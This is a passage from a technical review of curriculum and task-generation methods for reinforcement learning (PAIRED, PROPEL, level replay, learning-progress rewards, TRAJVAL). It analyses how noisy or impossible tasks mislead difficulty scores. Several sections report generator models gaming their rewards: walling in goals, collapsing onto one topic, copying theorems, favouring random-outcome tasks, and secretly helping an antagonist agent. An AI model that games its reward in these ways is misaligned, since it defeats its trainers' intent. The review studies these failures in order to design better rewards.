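| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero pays most for a single success, but a task with a very low pass rate seldom gets one. For a task with true pass rate p and n attempts, the average reward is

(1−p) − (1−p)^n

With eight attempts, this is largest at a pass rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 6%, so measuring the pass rate more precisely would push the generator toward tasks the solver almost always fails.

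Chae and colleagues found that their reward lowered final validation accuracy by 2% compared with the original. R-Zero uses a similar reward successfully, but Chae and colleagues suspect its gains come from other parts of the system. Their study covers one self-play system and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence that harder tasks are better. But it counts against the idea that a 50% pass rate is best for every system.

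Absolute Zero improved a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks by training it only on tasks the model had written itself. To keep out random tasks, the system runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Two fair coin flips agree half the time, so this check alone would admit about half of the programs that output a single coin flip.

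The choice of reward also affects which kind of randomness gets the highest reward. Absolute Zero gives the generator about 0.50 on average for a fair coin flip. For a random draw from four equally likely outcomes, which the solver guesses correctly 25% of the time, it gives about 0.65, almost exactly the maximum average. A generator could therefore get close to the maximum average reward without writing anything learnable, if such tasks got past the other checks.

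### PROPEL: predicting the pass rate from the generator

Rewards of this kind require the solver to attempt every candidate task several times. In software repair, one attempt can take tens of minutes because the solver has to search a project, edit files and run tests. PROPEL, which Wolf and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces most of these attempts with a prediction. They tested it on Python puzzles, mathematics problems and software repair. In the repair tasks, the generator plants a bug in a real Python project and the solver has to fix it.

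The first step is to build a set of labelled tasks. The untrained generator writes many tasks, and the solver attempts each one eight times. A task is labelled positive if the solver succeeds one, two or three times. For software repair, the solver makes only three attempts, and a task is labelled positive if one or two succeed.

Next, a frozen copy of the untrained generator reads each task, and a small classifier called a probe learns to predict the label from the copy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. These may contain information about a task's difficulty that the generator does not use when it writes. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.59 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5.

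The generator then trains by reinforcement learning without the solver. Each new task first goes through a validity check that takes little compute. For example, a puzzle's code must run, and a planted bug must make at least one previously passing test fail. An invalid task gets a reward of −0.2, and a valid one gets the probe's raw score. The probe always reads the frozen copy, so the generator can raise its reward only by writing different tasks, not by changing its hidden states.

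Finally, the solver attempts a fresh sample of tasks to measure their true difficulty. On Python puzzles, the share of generated tasks at the target difficulty rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. One puzzle at the target difficulty describes a function that sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last one, which is a roundabout way of adding up the list. The solver got it right in two of eight attempts.

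Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator on the solver's real results. This took about 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 for PROPEL, but only 14.0% of the tasks were on target. This is probably because real results show only whether a task is on target. The generator writes tasks in groups of four, and about two-thirds of the untrained generator's groups contain no on-target tasks. With real results, all the valid tasks in such a group get the same reward, whereas the probe still ranks them.

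The software results are less certain because they come from a single training run. On projects that the generator had not seen in training, the on-target share rose from 9.8% (6 of 61 bugs) to 19.6% (29 of 148). The other categories changed more. The share of bugs that the solver always fixed fell from 72.1% to 19.6%, and the share it never fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%. Restoring the original code would fix any of these bugs, so they are solvable in principle. But the solver gets only three attempts at each, so a bug that it fixes 30% of the time still has a 34% chance of looking impossible.

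### Collapse onto a few topics

Training against a fixed probe also made the tasks more alike. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, sorting and ordering, the most common topic, made up 31.8% of the Python puzzles before training and 73.5% after it.

One remedy is to use two probes and reward each valid task with the lower of their scores, so that a quirk of one probe can't earn a high reward by itself. This helped only slightly with the smaller solver. The most common topic still made up 68.5% of puzzles, and 17.3% of puzzles were on target. With the larger solver, the most common topic's share fell from 67.4% to 53.5%, but the on-target rate also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%.

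A second remedy worked better in a small trial with one run per variant. Wolf and colleagues collected valid but off-target tasks that the first probe had rated highly, and trained an auxiliary probe to reject them. The generator again received the lower of the two scores. The most common topic then made up 32.1% of puzzles, about the same as before training, and 15.3% were on target. The auxiliary probe failed by itself because it led the generator to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and the solver got 88.6% of them right in all eight attempts.

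### Whether the probe could favour noisy grading

PROPEL's probe learns from success counts alone, and an unreliable grader can produce the same counts as a hard task. If a bug is so easy that the solver always fixes it, but one of the project's tests fails at random half the time, the solver will appear to succeed once or twice in three attempts 75% of the time, far more often than for the bugs the generator wrote. With eight attempts, a task whose answer is a fair coin flip lands in the target band 36% of the time, and a task whose answer is drawn at random from four equally likely outcomes does so 79% of the time.

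The validity check might not catch such a bug. A test that fails at random can fail just after the generator edits the code, which would make even a harmless edit look like a valid bug. As a precaution, Wolf and colleagues excluded three projects known for unreliable behaviour, very slow tests or installation failures. They also ran each remaining project's tests once on the original code, and kept the project if no more than one test failed. But a test that fails in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of passing that single run.

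The probe would favour these tasks only if their noise correlated with something it can detect in the hidden states. This seems plausible for software, because unreliable tests often involve timing, network connections or concurrent processes, which are visible in the code. If the probe learned to detect these features, the generator could collapse onto such code as it did onto sorting. The auxiliary probe would not help, since it learns to reject only off-target tasks, and these would appear to be on target.

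The risk is lower for the Python puzzles, because the instructions forbid randomness, clocks and outside data, and the interpreter marks answers consistently. Hints can still mislead the solver, though. In one puzzle from the untrained generator, an input of 0 should return a list containing 0 according to the hint, but the code returns an empty list. If 0 is among the hidden test inputs, a solver that follows the hint will fail. The puzzle passed the validity check, and the solver failed it all eight times. If the solver had ignored the hint in two attempts, the puzzle would have counted as on target.

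Wolf and colleagues do not report testing for this effect. One way to do so would be to add randomly graded tasks to the labelled set and see whether the probe then gives similar new tasks higher scores. Marking the same solution several times would expose unreliable tests before they affect the labels, but not the misleading hint, because the interpreter marks the same program the same way every time.

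## Regret in generated environments and the problem of unsolvable levels

A solver's pass rate is zero both on impossible tasks and on tasks that are merely too hard for it. Regret can distinguish the two. It is the highest return any agent could achieve on a task minus the solver's return, where the return is the total reward from an attempt. Regret is zero on an impossible task, because even the best agent fails, and high on a task that is possible but too hard for the solver. Nobody has the best possible agent for every task, so researchers have to estimate regret, and most of the problems with using it come from these estimates.

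Most of this work uses simulated environments such as mazes, in which a generator places the walls, the starting point and the goal. Researchers call each arrangement a level.

### Why generators drift to impossible levels

A minimax generator gets more reward the worse the solver does. A maze generator with this reward can exploit it by walling in the goal, just as a question generator can by writing nonsense. Its reward then stays at the maximum, whereas the reward for a solvable maze falls as the solver learns it.

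Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, show mazes of this kind with unreachable goals. They also trained a simulated hopping robot while a generator applied extra forces to its joints. They first capped these forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax generator drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of the run.

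### PAIRED and its second agent

To prevent this, Dennis and colleagues added a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, which is the solver that the developers want to improve, and an antagonist, whose successes show that a level can be solved. Both make several attempts at each level, and the generator earns

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

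The generator and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. In the invented example below, each agent makes four attempts. A failed attempt earns 0, and one that reaches the goal earns up to 1, with faster routes earning more.

| Level | Protagonist's returns | Antagonist's best return | Minimax reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the goal is walled in | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
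| Easy: an open room | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hard: a long, winding path | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

A minimax generator earns most from the impossible level, and PAIRED's generator earns most from the hard one.

The bonus for speed also keeps levels from becoming too hard too soon. Suppose the protagonist always fails on two levels, and the antagonist earns 0.9 on the one with the shorter path and 0.5 on the other. The generator earns more from the first level. Once the protagonist can solve it, the generator has to find something harder.

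Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's protagonist solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a minimax generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, respectively, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

The paper also proves that PAIRED's protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist jointly make the best possible response to the protagonist. A protagonist that minimises worst-case regret will solve every solvable level if a single policy can do so and any success is worth clearly more than any failure. But training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

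Comparing the antagonist's best result with the protagonist's average also rewards luck, because a single success shows that a task can be passed but not that passing it takes skill. Suppose the two agents are equally able, each makes n attempts marked pass or fail, and each attempt passes with probability p. The antagonist passes at least once with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, so the estimated regret averages (1−p) − (1−p)^n, the same as Absolute Zero's average reward for its generator. Task C, the fresh coin flip, therefore scores about 0.50 here too, even though no agent could do better than the protagonist.

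### When the antagonist stagnates or gets help

The antagonist is useful only if it can solve levels that the protagonist can't. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can no longer train the protagonist.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in mazes that contain a key and a locked door. The agent could ignore both in most random mazes, but had to fetch the key in the test mazes. Neither of PAIRED's agents had learned to use the key, so both failed on levels that needed it and the estimated regret was zero. The generator was therefore not rewarded for making such levels, and the agents got no practice with the key. PAIRED did extremely poorly on the test mazes. On ordinary mazes without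 keys, it did about as well as training on random levels, which took half the time.

According to Mead and colleagues, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED by having the two agents learn partly by imitation and by giving a larger bonus for varied choices. Methods with a trained generator still tended to do worse than those that pick from random levels. Imitation also cannot help with a skill that neither agent has.

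The generator can also widen the gap by helping the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED in a robotics task where the generator applied forces while an agent was moving. The generator appeared to tell the two agents apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. The agents may have come to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. A maze generator has less opportunity to do this because it finishes the level before either agent starts.

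### Level replay

In Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), a program makes random levels, the solver attempts them, and a formula scores each one. The highest-scoring levels go into a buffer, and the solver trains on levels drawn from it. PLR needs neither an antagonist nor a trained generator. A variant called ACCEL also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels and scores the edited levels.

The formulas use the solver's value function V(s), which predicts the return it will get from situation s onward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced two widely used scores, each averaged over the steps of an attempt:

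MaxMC = average of [best return so far on this level − V(s)]

PVL = average of [how much better things went than V(s) predicted, or 0 if they went worse]

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the antagonist's reward with the reward from the solver's own best attempt. If that attempt earned 0.9 and the solver's current predicted reward is 0.3, the MaxMC score is 0.6, which suggests room to improve. Positive value loss (PVL) is high when the solver earns more than predicted.

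Both scores depend on accurate predictions. Suppose a solver reliably earns 0.9 on a maze but predicts 0.5 because it sees only a small area around itself. MaxMC gives the maze a score of 0.4, even though the solver has nothing left to learn there.

### What the scores select in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these scores mainly in a simulation where a robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal without hitting walls. They took a solver trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of its success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the solver on these levels again and compared each level's scores with the solver's success rate on it and with its learnability score p(1−p).

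MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the solver had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the solver predicts its returns poorly because it sees so little of each level.

The buffers contained few useful levels. The table gives averages over training.

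| Method | Learnability (maximum 0.25) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The solver succeeded 85% of the time on the levels in PLR's buffer, and those levels had almost no learnability, so it must have solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never. The levels it almost never solved made up roughly 15% of the buffer.

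Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures the success rate p directly. In the robot task, the solver attempts 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, and SFL keeps the 100 with the highest p(1−p) for training. A full run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR. The difference was small because the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. The extra attempts would take far longer in software repair.

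To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained solver on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst. The methods did about equally well on average across all the levels, but solvers trained with SFL did better on their worst levels. SFL also beat the replay methods in three other environments.

They then replaced p(1−p) with the exact failure rate, 1−p, and sampled only solvable levels. There, 1−p is close to true regret, because the best agent would succeed every time. The resulting solver did as well as SFL. When they allowed unsolvable levels too, the same score did poorly because it ranked those levels highest. So the failure rate is a good guide to what to train on if the unsolvable levels have already been removed.

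Other variants also gave a score of 0 to every level the solver never or always solved. Treating the remaining levels equally did worse than SFL but still beat the replay methods in both environments tested. Favouring the levels with the lowest nonzero success rates matched SFL in the robot task but did worse in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary. Much of the benefit thus came from dropping levels with uniform results, as DAPO does with groups of attempts.

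SFL assumes that outcomes are pass or fail and that levels behave the same way each time. Rutherford and colleagues tested it only on levels of this kind, so their results do not show how it would handle a level whose outcome is random.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Even exact regret can be high on levels where the solver has nothing more to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, but the solver cannot see which maze it is in. The correct arm earns +1 and the wrong one −1.

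The best return in each maze is 1, which a solver gets by always turning left in one and always turning right in the other. A solver that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both. Turning left more often would lower its regret in one maze and raise it in the other, so no policy can get the larger of the two regrets below 1.

Suppose the generator can also make ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure 0. Regret there can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes. The solver may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, even though guessing in the T-mazes would not stop it from doing so.

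Unlike a level with a walled-in goal, a T-maze passes the test of whether some agent can solve it. If the antagonist happens to turn the right way, the protagonist will appear to have something to learn. The learnability score p(1−p) has the same problem, because a solver that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum score. Similarly, an agent that always answers 62 would pass Task E, the pencil problem with a missing number, even though nothing in the question points to that answer.

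Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It starts in the usual way, on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets those levels aside, along with any the solver cannot tell apart from them, and repeats the process on the rest. In later stages, the solver keeps its earlier behaviour in any situation that could also arise in the levels already set aside. In theory, each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot increase the worst regret on the remaining ones.

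One experiment used 64 levers, of which one was correct. When the generator hid the answer, the game multiplied the rewards of +1 and −1 by ten. A solver that guesses then has a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2. PLR, which scored levels by exact regret, trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. Its solver failed even when it could see the correct lever, while ReMiDi's solver always chose correctly when the answer was visible. With hidden answers, both solvers succeeded about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate. ReMiDi also did better in simulated robotics, where it raised the average return of a four-legged robot from −50 to 257.

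Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One policy can often do well on every level, and rough estimates of regret are less prone to the problem than exact ones. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations could arise in the levels it has set aside. This can be computed in these small environments but may be impractical elsewhere.

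### A regret estimate that excludes unsolved levels

Mead and colleagues argue that PVL looks for the wrong thing, because hard levels usually go worse than the solver expects. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for moments when the solver seemed close to success. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, it builds on this inequality:

regret ≥ V_max − V(start)

V_max is the highest value that the rewards collected so far plus the predicted future return reach at any step of an attempt. For example, a solver might predict a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.7 after picking up the key, and then fail to open the door. If its predictions are accurate and the level always behaves the same way, it could repeat the actions that got it the key and expect 0.7 from there. The best agent must do at least that well, so regret is at least 0.4. The full score averages similar differences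 over many steps.

But predictions can be too high. A solver may also predict 0.7 when the goal is visible behind a solid wall, which would give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the solver has never solved.

On the test mazes that required a key, agents trained using PLR solved 84% with MNA, 29% with MaxMC and 3% with PVL. Agents trained using SFL solved 68%, and those trained on random levels solved 52%. Agents trained using MNA and a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it solved 93%, but training took about four times as long as with PLR.

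The results were different in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto storage squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with MaxMC as the score and 21% with MNA. Agents trained with PLR solved 36% with either score, and those trained with SFL solved 2%. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when a large share of the levels with nonzero scores are already difficult.

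### PACE and the size of an update

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it changes the solver. After an attempt, PACE makes a trial update from the old weights θ_old to new weights θ_new and computes

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

where α is the step size. The justification is the approximation that LILO uses to link improvement to the squared gradient. Yuan and colleagues call their assumptions idealised and offer the derivation only as motivation.

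On 12 mazes, PACE solved 83% on average and PLR 70%. Without the best and worst quarters of the results, the averages were 96.4% and 80.8%. The 95% intervals overlap, at 80–100% for PACE and 61–95% for PLR. Yuan and colleagues appear to have used the same 12 mazes to choose the training settings, which may have inflated the results. They did not compare PACE with SFL.

A large update can come from noise as well as from learning. For an update along a noisy estimate of the gradient,

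average of ‖estimate‖² = ‖true gradient‖² + variance of the estimate

When a task's outcome is a coin flip, the true gradient is zero but the variance is positive, so PACE would give the task a positive score. Deterministic mazes do not test for this.

### Solvable levels with no successes yet

A maze can have a path to the goal even if the solver has failed on every attempt. The table compares how such a maze and an impossible one are treated, assuming that failure earns no reward.

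| Score | Impossible level | Solvable level, no success yet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, or 1−p | Highest possible | Highest possible |
| 1−p, sampling only solvable levels | Never sampled | Highest possible |
| PAIRED | 0 | Positive only if the antagonist succeeds |
| MaxMC and PVL | Usually low | Usually low |
| p(1−p) | 0 | 0 |
| MNA | 0 | 0 |
| PACE | Untested | Untested |

PACE may give both levels a positive score. If the solver predicted some reward and got none, the training algorithm will usually still change the solver's weights. The size of that change depends on how far off the prediction was, which is weak evidence of whether a path exists.

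With the scores that assign zero, the solver's first success on a level must come from chance or from progress on other levels. ACCEL can help by making levels harder in small steps. In Sokoban, for example, one of its edits adds or removes a box together with its storage square, so a new level may be only slightly harder than one the solver can already solve.

Only 1−p restricted to solvable levels ranks the unsolved maze high and excludes the impossible one. This restriction requires information about solvability that the solver's attempts do not provide. In a maze, an ordinary path search can provide it. For language-model tasks, a generator can sometimes start from a known solution and build the problem around it.

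## Measuring learning progress

Learning progress is the change in a solver's performance over a stretch of training, whereas pass rates and regret describe its current performance. The pass rate for predicting a coin flip stays at 50% however long training lasts, so true progress is zero, while the pass rate on a learnable task rises. Learning progress is the most direct of these signals because a learnable task is, by definition, one on which training improves performance. But measuring it requires some training first, and an estimate from a few attempts can show progress where there is none.

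### Rewarding the fall in error

The idea comes from research on curiosity. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two rewards for an agent that learns to predict what it will observe. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write them as

error reward = e(θ_t)

progress reward = e(θ_t) − e(θ_{t+1})

Here e is the prediction error on the latest observation, and θ_t and θ_{t+1} are the model's weights before and after a training step on it. An agent rewarded for error stays in front of a noisy television, but one rewarded for progress should move on, because training does not make random images easier to predict.

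The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues applied the idea to goals by having agents practise those on which they were improving fastest. This steered the agents away from goals that were too easy or too hard. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the approach taught physical robots skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

The progress reward is flawed when the same observation is used for both training and measurement, as in the formula above. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin flip, sees heads (1) and moves its prediction to 0.51. Its error on that flip falls from 0.50 to 0.49, so it earns a reward of 0.01, and it would earn the same after tails. On the next flip, its error is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, so its average error is still 0.50. Measuring progress on fresh observations avoids this false gain.

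### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which measures progress on new observations and uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The agent then earns

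reward = predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

If the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.20 and the actual error is 0.05, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. On a screen of random pixels, the errors are about the same before and after the update, so the rewards scatter around zero.

A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on the new observation. The paper justifies the error model with a theorem about information gain, which measures how much new data change the range of weights that seem plausible. If the noise is Gaussian and the reward compares the current error with an average over earlier plausible weights, then

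reward ≥ information gain / c

for some positive constant c. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A comparison with a single old model lacks this guarantee and can give a negative reward even when the data were informative.

The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only guarantees that the reward is large when the gain is large. The reward can also be large when the gain is small. The theorem also averages over possible weights, whereas the error model averages over recent observations. So most of the evidence for LPM comes from experiments.

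In a maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents with LPM visited more places on average than agents with any other method in two tests with noise. They averaged 1,434 places when a wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. In a test where an agent drives a car up a hill, LPM covered 76.5% of the possible states without noise, and four other methods covered more. When the agent could trigger random observations, LPM covered the most, at 67.0%, and one of those four fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. LPM's results varied a lot across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

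### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Another approach keeps the prediction error as the reward but subtracts the part that comes from noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network with two outputs, a prediction and the variance σ² it expects around that prediction. The reward is

reward = squared error − η × σ²

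and the network trains to minimise

squared error / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × log σ²

where η and λ are adjustable weights. A high variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best variance is the average squared error divided by λ. With η and λ both set to 1, as in one of their experiments, the average reward therefore falls to zero once the variance output has caught up with the current error. This is the intended result for noise. But it also happens for something predictable that the network has not yet learned, so the method can give up on slow learners.

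In a simulated set of rooms with a noisy television, only agents that used the noise-subtraction reward explored much of the environment. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* later compared this reward with LPM's on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 was followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit. LPM's reward reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtraction reward took about 400 steps and favoured the random pairs for part of that time.

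Bhaskara and Wang estimate the noise with a separate network, the critic. They start from the total improvement on everything the agent has observed so far. When they add this up over a whole training run, the intermediate errors cancel. Each observation contributes its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. The final error is unknown during training, so the critic estimates it by learning to predict the error that remains after each update:

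reward = current error − critic's prediction of the remaining error

Using Schmidhuber's error reward amounts to assuming that training will eventually remove all of the error. Using his progress reward amounts to assuming that a single training step removes all the error that training can remove.

They tested this on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

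| What the agent sought | Final error |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

It is easier to learn how unpredictable something is than to learn to predict it. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps, long before the model had learned the fixed patterns.

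Rewarding the agent for the one-step fall in error did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a single measurement. Training and measuring on the same observation also produces a false gain, which probably contributed.

### Predicting progress on unseen goals

A solver that gets pass-or-fail marks has no prediction error to track, so its progress is a change in pass rate. Gaven and colleagues would ideally choose the goals that will improve most in the future, but as with most such methods they have to use past progress instead:

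estimated progress = |current pass rate − earlier pass rate|

The absolute value also gives priority to goals the agent is forgetting. Measuring both pass rates for every goal would take too many attempts, so MAGELLAN predicts them. It trains a small language model on recent outcomes to predict whether the agent will achieve a given goal. It also keeps older copies of this model and estimates progress as the difference between the old and new predictions. Since similar goals get similar predictions, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones.

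The test environment, Little-Zoo, has goals such as growing a plant or a lion from the objects available. About 80% of the goals are impossible because a needed object is missing, and only 0.1% involve carnivores, the hardest type. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates on unseen goals were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted a success rate of zero for every new goal. Among the methods that didn't use expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN brought the agent to a success rate of at least 90% on every type of goal.

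After training, the predictor's internal representation separated impossible goals from possible ones. A few carnivore goals appeared among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. Little-Zoo is deterministic, so the experiment did not include coin-flip tasks. In principle, MAGELLAN should handle a family of similar coin-flip tasks fairly well, because pooling their outcomes would give a steady prediction near 50%.

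### The direction of an update

Progress on a task matters most if it carries over to other tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generator for tasks that would move the solver in a useful direction. The developer chooses reference problems that represent the abilities the solver should gain. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new task, and g_ref is the gradient on the reference solutions, then a small training step of size η gives

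fall in reference loss ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

This product also grows with the length of g, so the reward uses only the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. PACE scores a maze by the size of the update, so it can reward a large update in a random direction. The cosine for a random direction would be near zero. A coin-flip task could still receive some reward, for example if its stored solution has the same format as the reference solutions.

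In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and solved coding tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the cosine reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. These are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation for mathematics was 2.9 points, so the mathematics gain is uncertain.

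In a second experiment, on formal theorem proving, the generator was given a theorem the solver had already proved and had to write a related one, with the original's proof as the reference. The generator learned to copy the original theorem, which gave a high cosine, and at one point 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

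CompassPlay also inherits a limit from pass-rate methods. It gives the alignment reward only to tasks with mixed results, so a task that the solver always fails earns none.

### TRAJVAL and the tasks it marks learnable

Zhou, Ling and colleagues measured progress directly on 2,048 mathematics tasks in *Beyond Solvability* (August 2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on all of them for 20 passes, with 16 attempts per task each time. Tasks that started with similar pass rates often developed very differently. Zhou and colleagues trace this kind of analysis to *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which used changes in a model's confidence during training to characterise examples in supervised learning.

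They sorted the tasks into six patterns. The table simplifies their rules.

| Pattern | Main rule | Marked learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Pass rate gains more than 0.4 | Yes |
| Gradual rise | Gains 0.15 to 0.4, or fluctuates strongly | Yes |
| Flat or noisy | Changes by −0.05 to 0.15 | Yes |
| Mastered | Above 0.9 from the start | No |
| Unlearned | Still below 0.1 at the end | No |
| Forgetting | Falls by more than 0.05 | No |

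To test whether a task's pattern was reproducible, the researchers trained the model separately on two smaller sets that shared 256 tasks. Cohen's kappa for the shared tasks' patterns across the two runs was 0.776, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.879 when the tasks were divided only into learnable and not learnable.

About 41% of the tasks counted as learnable. Training on these alone took 3.6 times fewer steps to reach the same final accuracy as training on the full set. But the labels came from a complete training run on the same tasks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the compute for that run largely cancels the saving.

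Their practical method, TRAJVAL, uses a shorter route. It trains a copy of the solver on a small random sample of tasks, 512 in the main experiments. The original solver and the trained copy then attempt every task in the pool, which gives an early and a late pass rate:

score = (1 − early rate) × max(0, late rate − early rate)

The first factor favours tasks with room to improve, and the second ignores tasks whose pass rate fell or stayed the same. TRAJVAL then samples tasks with higher scores more often. On mathematics, this raised the best accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 39.7% to 41.1%, and the model matched the baseline's best result in 66% as many steps. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6% to 51.9%.

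Much of this gain does not depend on measuring progress. A version of the score that used only the early pass rate reached 40.8% on mathematics and matched the full score on logic puzzles. Comparing tasks with equal early pass rates gives better evidence that measuring progress helps. Zhou and colleagues split each group of these tasks in half by measured gain and trained a separate model on each half. The half with larger gains produced the better model in all six comparisons. On the hardest mathematics tasks, the best accuracy was 43.4% for the larger-gain half and 33.8% for the other, although the averages over training were much closer, at 35.5% and 33.8%.

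### Gains that are only noise

A coin flip fits the flat pattern in the table, which counts as learnable. It can also get a positive TRAJVAL score. Suppose a solver makes n attempts before training and n after it, and its true pass rate p does not change. The measured change then has a standard error of

√(2p(1−p)/n)

If a task's success rate is near p at two checkpoints and is estimated from n attempts at each, the standard error of the measured change is about √(2p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 16, this is 0.18. Because p(1−p) is also the learnability score, progress is hardest to measure on the tasks with the highest scores.

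A coin-flip task measured this way shows a gain 43% of the time, a loss 43% of the time and no change 14% of the time. The average change is zero. But a score that replaces losses with zero keeps only the lucky half of the errors, and its average is

0.18 / √(2π) ≈ 0.07

TRAJVAL's first factor makes the bias slightly worse, because an unlucky early measurement increases both the apparent gain and the apparent room to improve. The full score for a coin flip averages 0.043, close to the 0.048 that a task whose pass rate rose from 5% to 10% would score with exact measurements.

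The way TRAJVAL turns scores into sampling weights also increases the influence of noise. It raises each score to the power 0.3 to keep a few tasks from dominating training, so a task with a tenth of another's score still gets half the other task's weight.

Adding attempts reduces the bias only slowly. Lowering the average gain of a coin flip from 0.07 to 0.01 would take about 800 attempts before training and 800 after. Counting losses as negative scores would remove the bias from the average, but a filter that picks the largest gains would still pick the luckiest coin flips. A high threshold works better. With 16 attempts before training and 16 after, only about 1% of coin flips would show a gain above 0.4, but that threshold would also exclude most tasks that improve slowly.

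Zhou and colleagues used existing collections of mathematics and logic problems, which should contain few problems with random answers. Rewarding a generator for measured gains would push it toward producing more of them.

### Hard tasks that training did not improve

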